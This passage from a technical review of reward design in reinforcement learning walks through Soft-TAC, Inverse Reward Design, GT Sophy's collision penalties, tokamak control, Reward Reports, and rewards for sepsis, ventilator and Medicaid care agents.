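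Soft-TAC also comes with a guarantee about mistakes. Let L be the loss for the answer the expert really believes. The losses for the two possible answers always add up to 2, so the loss for the opposite answer is 2 − L. If the expert gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability η, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

When the probability of a mistake, η, is below one half, reducing L always reduces the expected loss. This probability can differ between questions, and may be higher on near-ties. As long as some reward function fits all of the expert's real preferences, the mistakes don't change which reward function is best.

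The driver who values a hard stop at 4 minutes got the third question wrong once and then right twice. With cross-entropy, these conflicting answers lowered the estimate from about 4.3 to 3.8 minutes. With Soft-TAC and α = 1, the wrong answer exactly cancels one of the two right answers, so the estimate is about 4.1 minutes, the same as if the driver had answered each of the three questions once, correctly.

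The full guarantee holds only as the number of answers and α both grow without limit, whereas the researchers set α to 1 in their experiments. It doesn't cover preferences that the reward can't represent, like those of the nurse who prefers light dosing to both alternatives. It also doesn't cover questions that the expert gets wrong more than half the time, as might happen if most people misjudge the danger of a particular manoeuvre.

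In simpler tasks, Soft-TAC was at best slightly better than cross-entropy. With the 148 comparisons from the Lunar Lander study, agents landed on the pad in 70% of runs with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. With the task's standard reward, they landed on the pad in every run. Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who had tuned weights with TAC. It required no manual tuning, but somebody still had to judge the 148 pairs.

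The researchers also trained neural networks to predict rewards for a hopping robot and a robot arm, using ratings from six or seven people. Hoppers trained on rewards learned with the Soft-TAC and cross-entropy losses had average returns of 1,011 and 991, well below the 2,540 achieved with the task's own reward. For the arm, the averages were −23 and −31, again well below the −3 achieved with the original reward. The difference between the two losses was not significant on either task.

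### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* first describes an attempt to learn a reward for driving fast. A program compared pairs of laps by the game's built-in drivers and labelled the faster lap as better, producing 1,429 comparisons. Each method then learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the other weights stayed fixed. The researchers trained agents on the resulting rewards and tested them in all 552 of the game's cars.

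| Reward | Weight on progress | Lap time in seconds | Incomplete laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC was significantly better than both alternatives on lap time and incomplete laps. The researchers traced the difference to comparisons that the reward got wrong. With cross-entropy, these pulled the weight down as much as the others pulled it up, so it stopped rising at 0.5. With Soft-TAC, their influence faded, so the weight kept rising.

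This shows well how the two losses behave, but it is a weak test of learning from experts because the labels came from a stopwatch and only one weight was unknown. A practitioner could have tried a few larger values for that weight by hand, although each would have required training another agent.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 79 races and grouped them by car, and domain experts ranked the videos in each group from most aggressive to most timid. The rankings yielded 118 comparisons. Each method learned two weights for each style, a reward for overtaking and a penalty for collisions.

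| Style and term | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive: reward for overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive: penalty for collisions | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Timid: reward for overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid: penalty for collisions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The weights make sense for each style, and the trained agents drove very differently. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents tried to overtake more, collided more, left the track more and finished higher than the timid ones. The timid agents were significantly more cautious than agents trained on the default reward, but their differences from the cross-entropy agents fell just short of significance. Each learned reward had only six training runs. The researchers also chose which policies to evaluate by how well they showed the intended style, but they did this for every reward, so it shouldn't have favoured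 Soft-TAC.

The aggressive agents left the track more often than agents trained on either of the other rewards, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtaking or finish significantly higher. The researchers suggest that the agents lost any advantage by spinning after collisions and running onto slippery ground. A game designer who wanted an aggressive opponent that was also harder to beat would have had to train the agent and watch it race to discover that this reward didn't produce one.

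## Revising the reward after watching the trained agent

When a trained agent disappoints, the practitioner usually shows the expert some rollouts (runs of the trained policy), edits the reward in response to the expert's complaint, and trains again. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes this cycle for a self-driving car. An engineer picks some representative traffic scenes and writes a reward that produces good driving in all of them. When test drives reveal a scene where the car behaves badly, the engineer adds it to the set and revises the reward. The cycle may continue after release, because real roads produce situations nobody foresaw.

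### How an edit can undo an agreement

Suppose the driver and the practitioner have agreed that a trip costs one point per minute and four per hard stop. The driver watches the trained car and complains that it waits too long at junctions. The practitioner doubles the weight on time, the car pulls out sooner, and the driver is satisfied. But the edit has also cut the price of a hard stop from four minutes to two, which conflicts with the driver's earlier answers:

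| The driver preferred | To | Cost in minutes before the edit | Cost in minutes after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 minutes, no hard stops | 20 minutes, three hard stops | 26 against 32 | 26 against 26 |
| 20 minutes, one hard stop | 25 minutes, no hard stops | 24 against 25 | 22 against 25 |
| 27 minutes, no hard stops | 20 minutes, two hard stops | 27 against 28 | 27 against 24 |

The new reward ties the first pair and reverses the third, so its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on these answers falls from 1 to 0. The driver sees only the car's behaviour, and may have watched it only at junctions. The practitioner has fixed the symptom, but neither of them has gone back to the earlier answers. A penalty for waiting at a clear junction would have left the penalty for a hard stop unchanged. The reward may not have been at fault, since the car might only have needed more training.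 The reward might also have been overfit to one algorithm.

The practitioner can catch edits that reverse earlier agreements by keeping every answer the expert has given and checking the reward function against all of them after each edit, as programmers rerun old tests. This takes seconds and no training. He and Dragan describe the revision cycle but don't measure how often edits reverse earlier agreements, so the rate in real projects is unknown.

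### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

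Their method starts by assuming that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what they truly want:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, w* is the set that would express what the designer wants, and β says how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this around, to give the probability of each possible w* given the weights that Alice wrote:

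P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*)

Suppose the training map has two routes, one over six squares of dirt and the other over three of grass. The penalty for dirt is 1 point per square. Alice can set the penalty for grass at 1 or 3, and she chooses 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. She leaves the penalty for lava at 0. The robot considers two possible true penalties for grass, 1 and 3, and two for lava, 0 and 10, and initially treats all four combinations as equally likely.

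If the true penalty for grass is 3, the total penalty is 6 for the dirt route and 9 for the grass route. With β = 1, Alice then has a 95% chance of writing the reward that leads to the dirt route. If the true penalty for grass is 1, the grass route's total penalty is 3, and she has a 5% chance of writing the dirt-route reward by mistake.

| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Probability before seeing Alice's reward | Probability after |
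| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 48% |
| 3 | 10 | 25% | 48% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 25% | 2% |

The reward Alice set for grass is informative because it affected the route. The training map had no lava, so any reward for lava would have led to the same route, and the value she chose is therefore uninformative.

The robot can now cross one square of lava or take a detour over six squares of dirt. Alice's reward, taken literally, favours the lava because it gives lava a penalty of 0. Averaging over the four possibilities also favours the lava, with an expected penalty of 5 against 6 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it still considers plausible. The penalty for lava is then 10, so the robot takes the detour.

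They tested the method on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robots were misled because this program could mistake lava for a target. The robots that used the method had a harder inference to make, because they had to find weights on the raw numbers that would explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and judge how uncertain those weights were.

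The researchers supplied the rewards in these tests themselves, in some cases at random, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistake the method expects. Booth and colleagues' study of Hungry-Thirsty suggests that many don't. P25's reward failed in the task P25 wrote it for, and a robot using this method would take the endless drinking as evidence that P25 wanted it to drink. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors. They also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

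The method also needs a record of the situations the designer had in mind. This record is useful even without the mathematics, because a driver who has approved rollouts only on dry roads has given no opinion about ice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same model of the designer but doesn't require the true reward to be a weighted sum.

### Searching for scenes that expose a fault

Instead of making the robot cautious, He and Dragan use the same model to decide what the designer should look at next. Their program proposes the environment M that should reduce its uncertainty about the true weights the most:

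gain(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's reward for M)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the lava example, the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about lava and only about 0.28 bits about grass, so it would show Alice a map with lava. She would then discover the gap in her reward before the robot left the laboratory.

The designer can either write one reward that works in every environment so far, which means rechecking the earlier ones, or write a reward for the new environment alone and let the program combine it with the rewards for the other environments. The second option is less work for the designer.

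He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that had to move into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution each had ten minutes to get used to the reward's six terms, then designed rewards over four rounds. He and Dragan compared the program's proposed scenes with randomly chosen scenes and with scenes that had the most obstacles and traffic close by.

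Nobody knew the correct reward, so the researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules, such as not colliding, not leaving the road and not stopping. The program's proposals led to the fewest violations. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with only two other cars, where the car crashed. In other scenes the car broke none of the rules but narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts rated badly. A person still has to watch the car drive, because automatic checks would have passed those runs.

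The experts wrote the rewards themselves, so the study didn't test whether a practitioner can understand a driver's complaint. The program can also propose only scenes that its simulator can produce, so if the simulator has no ice, nobody will see how the car drives on ice. Each round requires a plan for every candidate reward in every candidate scene, which is quick for this simple car but impractical when each plan means training an agent. He and Dragan do not solve that problem.

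### Exploring many behaviours at once

Another way to shorten the cycle is to let the expert look through many behaviours without retraining in between. Shi, Zhu and colleagues presented such a system in *Interactive Reward Tuning* at the robotics conference IROS in 2024. They first train one policy that can follow any set of reward weights. The system then samples many sets, records the behaviour each one produces, and plots the behaviours as points on a map, with similar ones close together. The user selects a group of points to see sample videos, the weights that produced them and charts of the agent's movements.

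The researchers demonstrate this with a simulated two-legged robot that is supposed to do the splits. The user finds two clusters on the map. In the larger one, the weights favour straight legs and a straight torso, and the robot stays upright until it falls over. In the smaller one, it attempts the splits. The user filters out runs that end with the torso on the ground or the legs bent, then chooses the weights from the few runs that remain.

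To measure efficiency, the researchers simulated users who searched for a hidden target among 200 points. A score of 1 means the user found the target exactly. The interactive method took 15 queries on average to reach the scores in the last row.

| Method | Score with noisy users | Score with users who tend to pick the better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing pairs | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |
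| Picking the best and grouping the rest | 0.934 | 0.919 |
| Interactive tuning | 0.954 | 0.972 |

These query counts make the interactive method look better than it is. One of its queries asks the user to judge which of two whole clusters is better on average, which could require a real person to watch several videos and read charts. Fifteen of these may take longer than 15 comparisons between two clips. The simulation also assumed that the map captured everything the user cared about, but a real map might place a smooth trip next to a near miss. And the system adjusts only the weights, so it can't add a missing term.

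More recent methods, such as Eureka and its successors, automate the practitioner's half of the cycle, but they check each new reward against a task metric rather than what the expert has agreed to.

### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

Sony AI trained the agent GT Sophy to race against the world's best players of the video game Gran Turismo Sport. It had to win without driving unfairly, but racing has no exact definition of fairness. Judges called stewards decide, based on context, who deserves a penalty for a collision. The data the agent received from the game showed only that two cars had touched, not who was at fault.

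For the racing agent in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), Sony AI's researchers wrote the reward as a weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand. Stewards and test drivers judged the trained agents. A retired competitive driver identified the situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, and the researchers built practice scenarios around those situations.

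Some revisions addressed racing tactics rather than etiquette. When the agent earned reward only for progress along the track, it learned to follow a fast opponent without trying to pass. The researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Because the two were equal, the agent couldn't gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking.

Collisions were harder. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) gives the history:

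| Collision penalty | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| A penalty for any collision | Braked too cautiously and gave way when opponents approached |
| A very large penalty for any collision, as a demonstration | Pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and drove alone |
| Penalties only for collisions that the agent seemed to have caused | Found loopholes, pushed opponents aside and blocked aggressively |
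| A small penalty for any collision, plus larger ones for serious offences | Raced competitively with few infractions |

The researchers wanted to train a program to assign blame for collisions but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. The agents learned to get around every version. Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, tried the latest agents and warned that officials would disqualify them.

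The version that worked used up to three collision penalties. One applied to any contact. Another applied to hitting a car from behind and grew with the square of the difference in speed. A third, used on the fastest track, covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and the others punished clear offences without making the agent timid.

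The first version also penalised any contact, and it made the agents too cautious. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving skills and better practice opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars. Something other than the reward could therefore have caused the timid driving.

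GT Sophy lost the July event 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged its neural network, improved its training and its practice opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52, with two penalties for excessive contact.

Part of the experts' judgement never entered the reward. Training produced thousands of policies, which still differed slightly after performance had levelled off. Automatic tests narrowed these down, a committee reviewed scores and videos, and test drivers raced the finalists. For the crowded start on the fastest track, the researchers tried many rewards before one produced a policy that the test drivers accepted. In the October race they used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a more competitive one. Someone who copied only the reward function might therefore get an agent that follows racing etiquette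 less well. The later Soft-TAC experiments in Gran Turismo 7 moved more of this judgement into the reward by learning weights from experts' rankings.

### Plasma control in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, for nuclear fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained agents to control a tokamak in Switzerland. Each agent set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They write that "a designer" specifies the objectives, but do not say whether physicists or machine learning researchers wrote the reward terms.

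The physicists' goals were at least easy to measure. The targets included the plasma's current, position and shape, and could change during a run. The team considered it reasonable to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of the target and the shape within 2 centimetres. In the first demonstration, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Breaking a limit, such as the one on the current in each coil, ended the simulated run with a large negative reward.

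The reward at each step combined the objectives as follows:

1. Measure the gap between each quantity and its target.
2. Convert each gap into a quality score between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the scores with a formula that gives extra importance to the worst one, such as a weighted geometric mean.

Suppose the current scores 0.9 and the shape 0.1, with equal weights. The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Raising the current's score to 1 would increase the mean only to 0.32, while raising the shape's score to 0.2 would increase it to 0.42. The agent therefore gains most by improving the lowest score. The same formula would suit the nurse who preferred light dosing, since it gives scores of (4, 4) a value of 4 and scores of (10, 0) or (0, 10) a value of 0.

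The team made what they call minor adjustments to the reward for each new plasma shape. To hold two separate plasmas in the machine at once, they rewarded steady positions and rising currents, and let the agent find suitable shapes. They also used the reward to compensate for known faults in the equipment and the simulator. A coil's power supply could stick at zero when its current changed direction, so they added an objective that discouraged currents near zero, and the agent learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero. They used rewards and ended episodes early to keep the agent away from conditions where the simulator was known to be inaccurate.

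Degrave and colleagues advise specifying as little as possible so that the agent can find its own solution. When they specified only a steady position and current, the agent chose a rounder plasma, which is naturally more stable. Specifying so little would be riskier on a public road, where an agent can meet a short list of targets and still frighten other people. In the tokamak, the designers could state the main dangers as numerical limits.

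Small, persistent errors remained in some quantities. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) addresses these errors and also notes the difficulty of writing a reward that an agent can learn from and that produces accurate control. It proposes reward shaping to improve precision and gives the agent direct information about its current and accumulated errors.

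### Recording who chose what

Sony AI published its revisions a year after the races, but many projects leave no record of theirs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that the team updates for as long as the system is in use. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) set out an earlier version, based on the "model cards" that describe trained models and the "datasheets" that describe data.

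| Section | Examples of what the team records |
| --- | --- |
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward was in use |
| Optimisation intent | What the reward is for, where its measures came from, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests are at stake, and how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How the team measured each term and decided on its scale |
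| Evaluation | Test results, and any unexpected behaviour after release |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what should trigger an extra review, and a log of changes |

For GT Sophy, the log could record that any contact is penalized because agents found loopholes in rules about blame. Someone who later found the agent too timid would then know what might happen if they removed the penalty. For the car, the implementation section could record that a hard stop counts as much as four minutes of travel time, based on three of the driver's answers. The practitioner could review those answers whenever a weight changes. The template doesn't require this, so the practitioner would have to add it.

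There is little evidence that teams use Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project. Meta's designers helped with the report on their chatbot, BlenderBot 3. That report raises questions such as who can veto the chatbot's public operation and what output would make Meta take it offline. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports as a promising example of documentation that changes with a system, but a favourable discussion isn't evidence that a team has used one. Gilbert and colleagues didn't test whether keeping a report helps a team catch an edit that overrides what an expert agreed to.

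## When clinicians, patients and other stakeholders disagree

One doctor's approval of a treatment policy can leave out the views of patients and of many other doctors, who may prescribe something else. The doctor who approves the policy won't receive the treatment, whereas a driver who approves a self-driving car's behaviour will usually ride in the car.

### Survival as the only reward

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors try to keep up the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned from hospital records to recommend doses of both in four-hour steps. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

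Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied to critics who doubted the AI Clinician's policy. The critics had used the kind of estimate that had favoured the AI Clinician and found that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. Such estimates count only patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, and the patients who got no drugs were the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this bias couldn't explain their result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors on average than doctors gave. A reward for survival alone does make these estimates noisier, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

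The critics also stressed short-term goals, such as preventing low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials comparing blood pressure targets had found no difference in death rates. They added that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. They rewarded 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients".

The trials are a good reason to distrust the short-term proxies, but they don't show that survival is all that matters to patients. The AI Clinician's reward was the same whether a surviving patient went home or spent 90 days on a ventilator, and whether a death was peaceful or followed weeks of invasive treatment. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues have since made a similar argument in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (2026). They write that sepsis is the natural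 end of life for some frail patients, and that treatment should balance longer life against comfort and dignity. They want patients and families to help set the goals, and warn that data in which every death counts as a failure will bias models towards more aggressive treatment. Their article is an opinion piece, so it doesn't settle how many patients would choose comfort over a chance of survival.

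### Adding organ failure scores

Other researchers reward improvement along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gives 15 points if the patient survives intensive care and takes away 15 if not. At each earlier step, the reward is

r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁(SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

SOFA is a standard score for organ failure, and lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen. SOFA′ and lactate′ are the values at the next step, and the square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The constants are negative, so the agent loses points when a patient gets worse or stays ill. Tanh limits how much a single change in lactate can affect the reward.

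Because of that limit, the agent can earn a net reward when a patient's lactate rises and then returns to where it started. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the agent loses about 1.0 times the size of C₂. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the agent gains about 3.0 times the size of C₂ (ignoring discounting). A doctor who agreed that falling lactate is good would not have agreed to reward this pattern. Potential-based shaping would have made the gains and losses cancel.

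*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that a policy trained with this formula recommended lower doses of both treatments for severely ill patients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a SOFA-based reward with a penalty for vasopressors to discourage needlessly aggressive use. The penalty builds one position in the dispute over dosing into the reward, and steers policies away from the higher doses that the AI Clinician tended to recommend.

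It is hard to tell how much of the difference between two policies comes from their rewards. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained sepsis treatment policies on records of 7,956 patients. One reward was based on hourly changes in the predicted risk of death. The others combined long-term survival with organ failure at the end of the stay, weighted by a constant. Lu and colleagues say the choice of constant reflects subjective priorities. The policies changed with the reward, but they also changed when the researchers altered only the random numbers used to start training. A doctor who dislikes a policy may therefore be objecting to an effect of those random numbers rather than to the priorities in the reward.

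Clinicians have had some say in these rewards. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* based its reward on the predicted odds of death because the researchers' clinical colleagues recommended it, and noted how little medical literature there was on what to optimise in sepsis. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same three terms as the 2017 formula, with weights set by clinicians, while *Sepsis World Model* (2019) simply borrowed the formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), a review of 21 intensive care studies by Liu, See and colleagues, describes a reward for taking patients off ventilators that followed an existing hospital protocol.

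Asking a different clinician might have produced a different reward. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Without AI advice, the physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every option, and 47% of the physicians' choices were ones the panel considered optimal.

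The AI system in the study agreed with the panel even less often. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 32% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation in the study chose one 56% of the time, often by adjusting poor advice, but this was not significantly better than having no advice. The panel's ratings were a consensus, so the results don't show where the five experts disagreed. They also don't show what patients would have wanted.

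### What clinicians decided about ventilators

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a European project to recommend ventilator settings. They object to rewards based only on mortality, because a patient's death may have little to do with how well doctors set the ventilator.

| Decision | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| The main aim is less time on the ventilator, and the second is to keep vital signs safe | Researchers and clinicians |
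| Which vital signs and blood measurements matter, and their safe ranges | Researchers and experienced physicians |
| How to group the ventilator settings into ranges | Clinicians |
| A gap of six hours ends a period of ventilation | Researchers and clinical partners |
| How to combine the two aims in one reward | Researchers, after experiments |

Each hour, the agent earns up to 1 point for keeping seven measurements within their safe ranges and loses 1 point as a time penalty. It also earns a bonus for ventilator-free days, usually the number of days left in the first month when the patient comes off the ventilator.

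These details involve several value judgements. Three of the seven measurements concern oxygen, and together they have half the total weight. Two of them measure oxygen saturation in different ways, so the reward partly counts the same thing twice. The treatment of death is more contentious. Some researchers give zero ventilator-free days to anyone who dies within the month, but Yousuf and colleagues count the days between leaving the ventilator and dying, to distinguish deaths on the ventilator from later deaths. With a 30-day limit, a patient who leaves the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 25 gets 20 days, the same as one who leaves on day 10 and survives, though a patient's family might not consider those outcomes equal.

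The researchers give the bonus every hour because a single bonus at the end was hard to balance against the reward for staying in the safe ranges. But this can work against the main aim by rewarding longer stays on the ventilator. Suppose all seven measurements stay in range, so the point gained for safety cancels the point lost for time. Three days on the ventilator leave 27 ventilator-free days, and ten days leave 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the researchers used for one algorithm, the hourly bonus adds up to 46 times its weight over the three-day stay and 61 times over the ten-day stay. Yousuf and colleagues say the bonus doesn't encourage longer stays because it falls to zero by the end of the month, but in this example it falls too slowly to offset the extra hours.

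The researchers tested the reward on past records from 12,572 patients. With the new reward, the algorithm's values for patients' treatment correlated at 0.37 with staying in the safe ranges, compared with 0.04 for a reward that combined mortality and safe ranges. The correlation with time on the ventilator was −0.33 for both. Longer time on the ventilator therefore tended to go with lower values, despite the problem with the bonus, but the new reward was no better than the old one on the clinicians' main aim.

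The trained policies also had higher estimated returns than the clinicians' recorded decisions. This is weak evidence of better care, because the clinicians weren't trying to maximise this reward. Yousuf and colleagues call for trials with patients and planned a study at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland.

### Preventing hospital visits

*Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to suggest what care teams should do next for patients with complicated medical and social needs. The patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The agent chose from nine actions, such as help with food, housing or a chronic illness, which were based on clinical experts' consensus and existing protocols. The reward function penalised emergency visits and hospital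 stays, and rewarded lowering a patient's risk score and choosing an action that matched the patient's main type of risk. A separate rule blocked clinically inappropriate actions.

The researchers used records of 3,175 patients and kept 318 for testing. A model trained on the records predicted that 46% of patients would have an emergency visit or hospital stay if care teams followed the agent, compared with 58% under usual care. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 2 to 22 percentage points. These outcomes are simulated, so their accuracy depends on how well the model predicts what would happen after actions the care teams didn't take.

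The agent reached this result by offering very different help:

| Type of help | Share of care teams' actions | Share of agent's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic illness | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use | Under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health | 34% | 4% |
| Housing | 10% | 3% |
| Food | 9% | 1% |

Basu and colleagues reviewed 200 cases in which the agent and the care team differed. They say the agent often recognised that substance use was behind a patient's anxiety or depression. They also say it connected hunger to diabetes and bad housing to breathing problems. That is hard to reconcile with how rarely it recommended food or housing.

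The reward is another possible explanation. The agent earns little when regular meals prevent hunger but not a hospital visit. In this group, 23% of patients lacked reliable access to food and 27% lacked stable housing. Some of them might care more about those problems than about their risk of an emergency visit. Hospital stays are expensive, so this reward may fit an insurer's priorities better than a patient's.

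### Mixing patients' and physicians' views

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) try to make the balance between patients' and physicians' preferences explicit in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*. They cite a study of cholesterol drugs in which patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, then about how they would take the drug and how often. Providers ranked those last two lowest of six features. Pooling the two groups' answers would hide this disagreement.

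PiPrO starts with two numerical summaries of the same case, which a language model produces from a community-facing and a physician-facing description. One small neural network scores both, and the program combines the scores:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The result is a prediction, such as whether a patient will take a medicine as prescribed. The program learns α by reinforcement learning and is rewarded for agreeing with the two groups' feedback. α also sets how much each group's agreement counts towards that reward.

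The researchers simulated 10,000 cases, with no real patients or physicians taking part. Community feedback was sometimes wrong at random, while physician feedback was scarcer and sometimes biased towards predicting that patients would take the medicine. α moved towards the physicians as community feedback got noisier, and towards the community as physician feedback got more biased. It stayed near 0.5 when both were poor.

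The learned α was often too extreme. Predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions that the researchers checked, but the learned α tended towards 0 or 1 when only one group's feedback was poor. In one test with no added noise or bias, it rose almost to 1. The reward probably explains part of this. If predictions agree with the community 90% of the time and with physicians 80% of the time, the reward is 0.9α + 0.8(1 − α), which is highest when α is 1. The program can therefore increase its reward by giving all the weight to the group that is easier to agree with. A mild penalty for extreme values of α wasn't enough to prevent this.

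Each simulated case also has a correct answer, so any disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake, whereas Templin and colleagues say that neither side is wrong in the disagreement over cholesterol drugs. PiPrO also uses the same α for every case, so it can't follow patients on how often to take a drug and physicians on its side effects.

### A reward model for each person

Another approach is to learn what each person wants before combining anything. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that does this through conversation:

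1. The user names a value, such as respect, and sees a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour.
2. The user explains whether the agent acted respectfully in each one.
3. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider.
4. The user responds, and can go back and revise the earlier explanations.
5. The system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify.

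The language model then uses the whole conversation to label new behaviour 1 if it fits the user's definition and 0 if it doesn't. Because its input includes complete trajectories, it can apply rules about the order of events, such as collecting rubbish before picking apples.

The researchers ran two studies, which they also report in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In one, participants judged whether an agent behaved respectfully towards its neighbours in an orchard. In the other, participants decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Within each study, everyone labelled the same 50 scenarios after the conversation. Agreement is measured with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The other figures are the percentage of a person's labels that each model predicted correctly, and guessing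 would score about 50%.

| | Orchard | Self-driving car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Agreement between participants | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Language model with full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without step 3 or 4 | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, 30 labels each | 48% | 77% |

Participants in the orchard study used 12 different features to judge respect. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. A single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, which suggests that participants meant different things by respect. But the networks were small, and even those trained for one person did poorly. For the car, where people agreed more, pooling the labels reduced accuracy only slightly. Networks trained for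 one person scored 14 points higher than the conversation in that study, but they needed 30 labels per person, while the conversation used six examples. A practitioner could have several stakeholders label the same trajectories first, and build separate models only if their labels differ.

The conversation may also have changed what people wanted. Several participants said the system's suggestions made them rethink their definition of respect, and they labelled the scenarios afterwards. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit, because people often work out their preferences only when they have to apply them. But if a language model suggests that respectful agents collect rubbish and the user agrees, it is hard to tell whether the reward represents the user's idea or the model's. All the participants came from one university. The researchers did not train any agents on the rewards, and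 they left open how to combine the individual models.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

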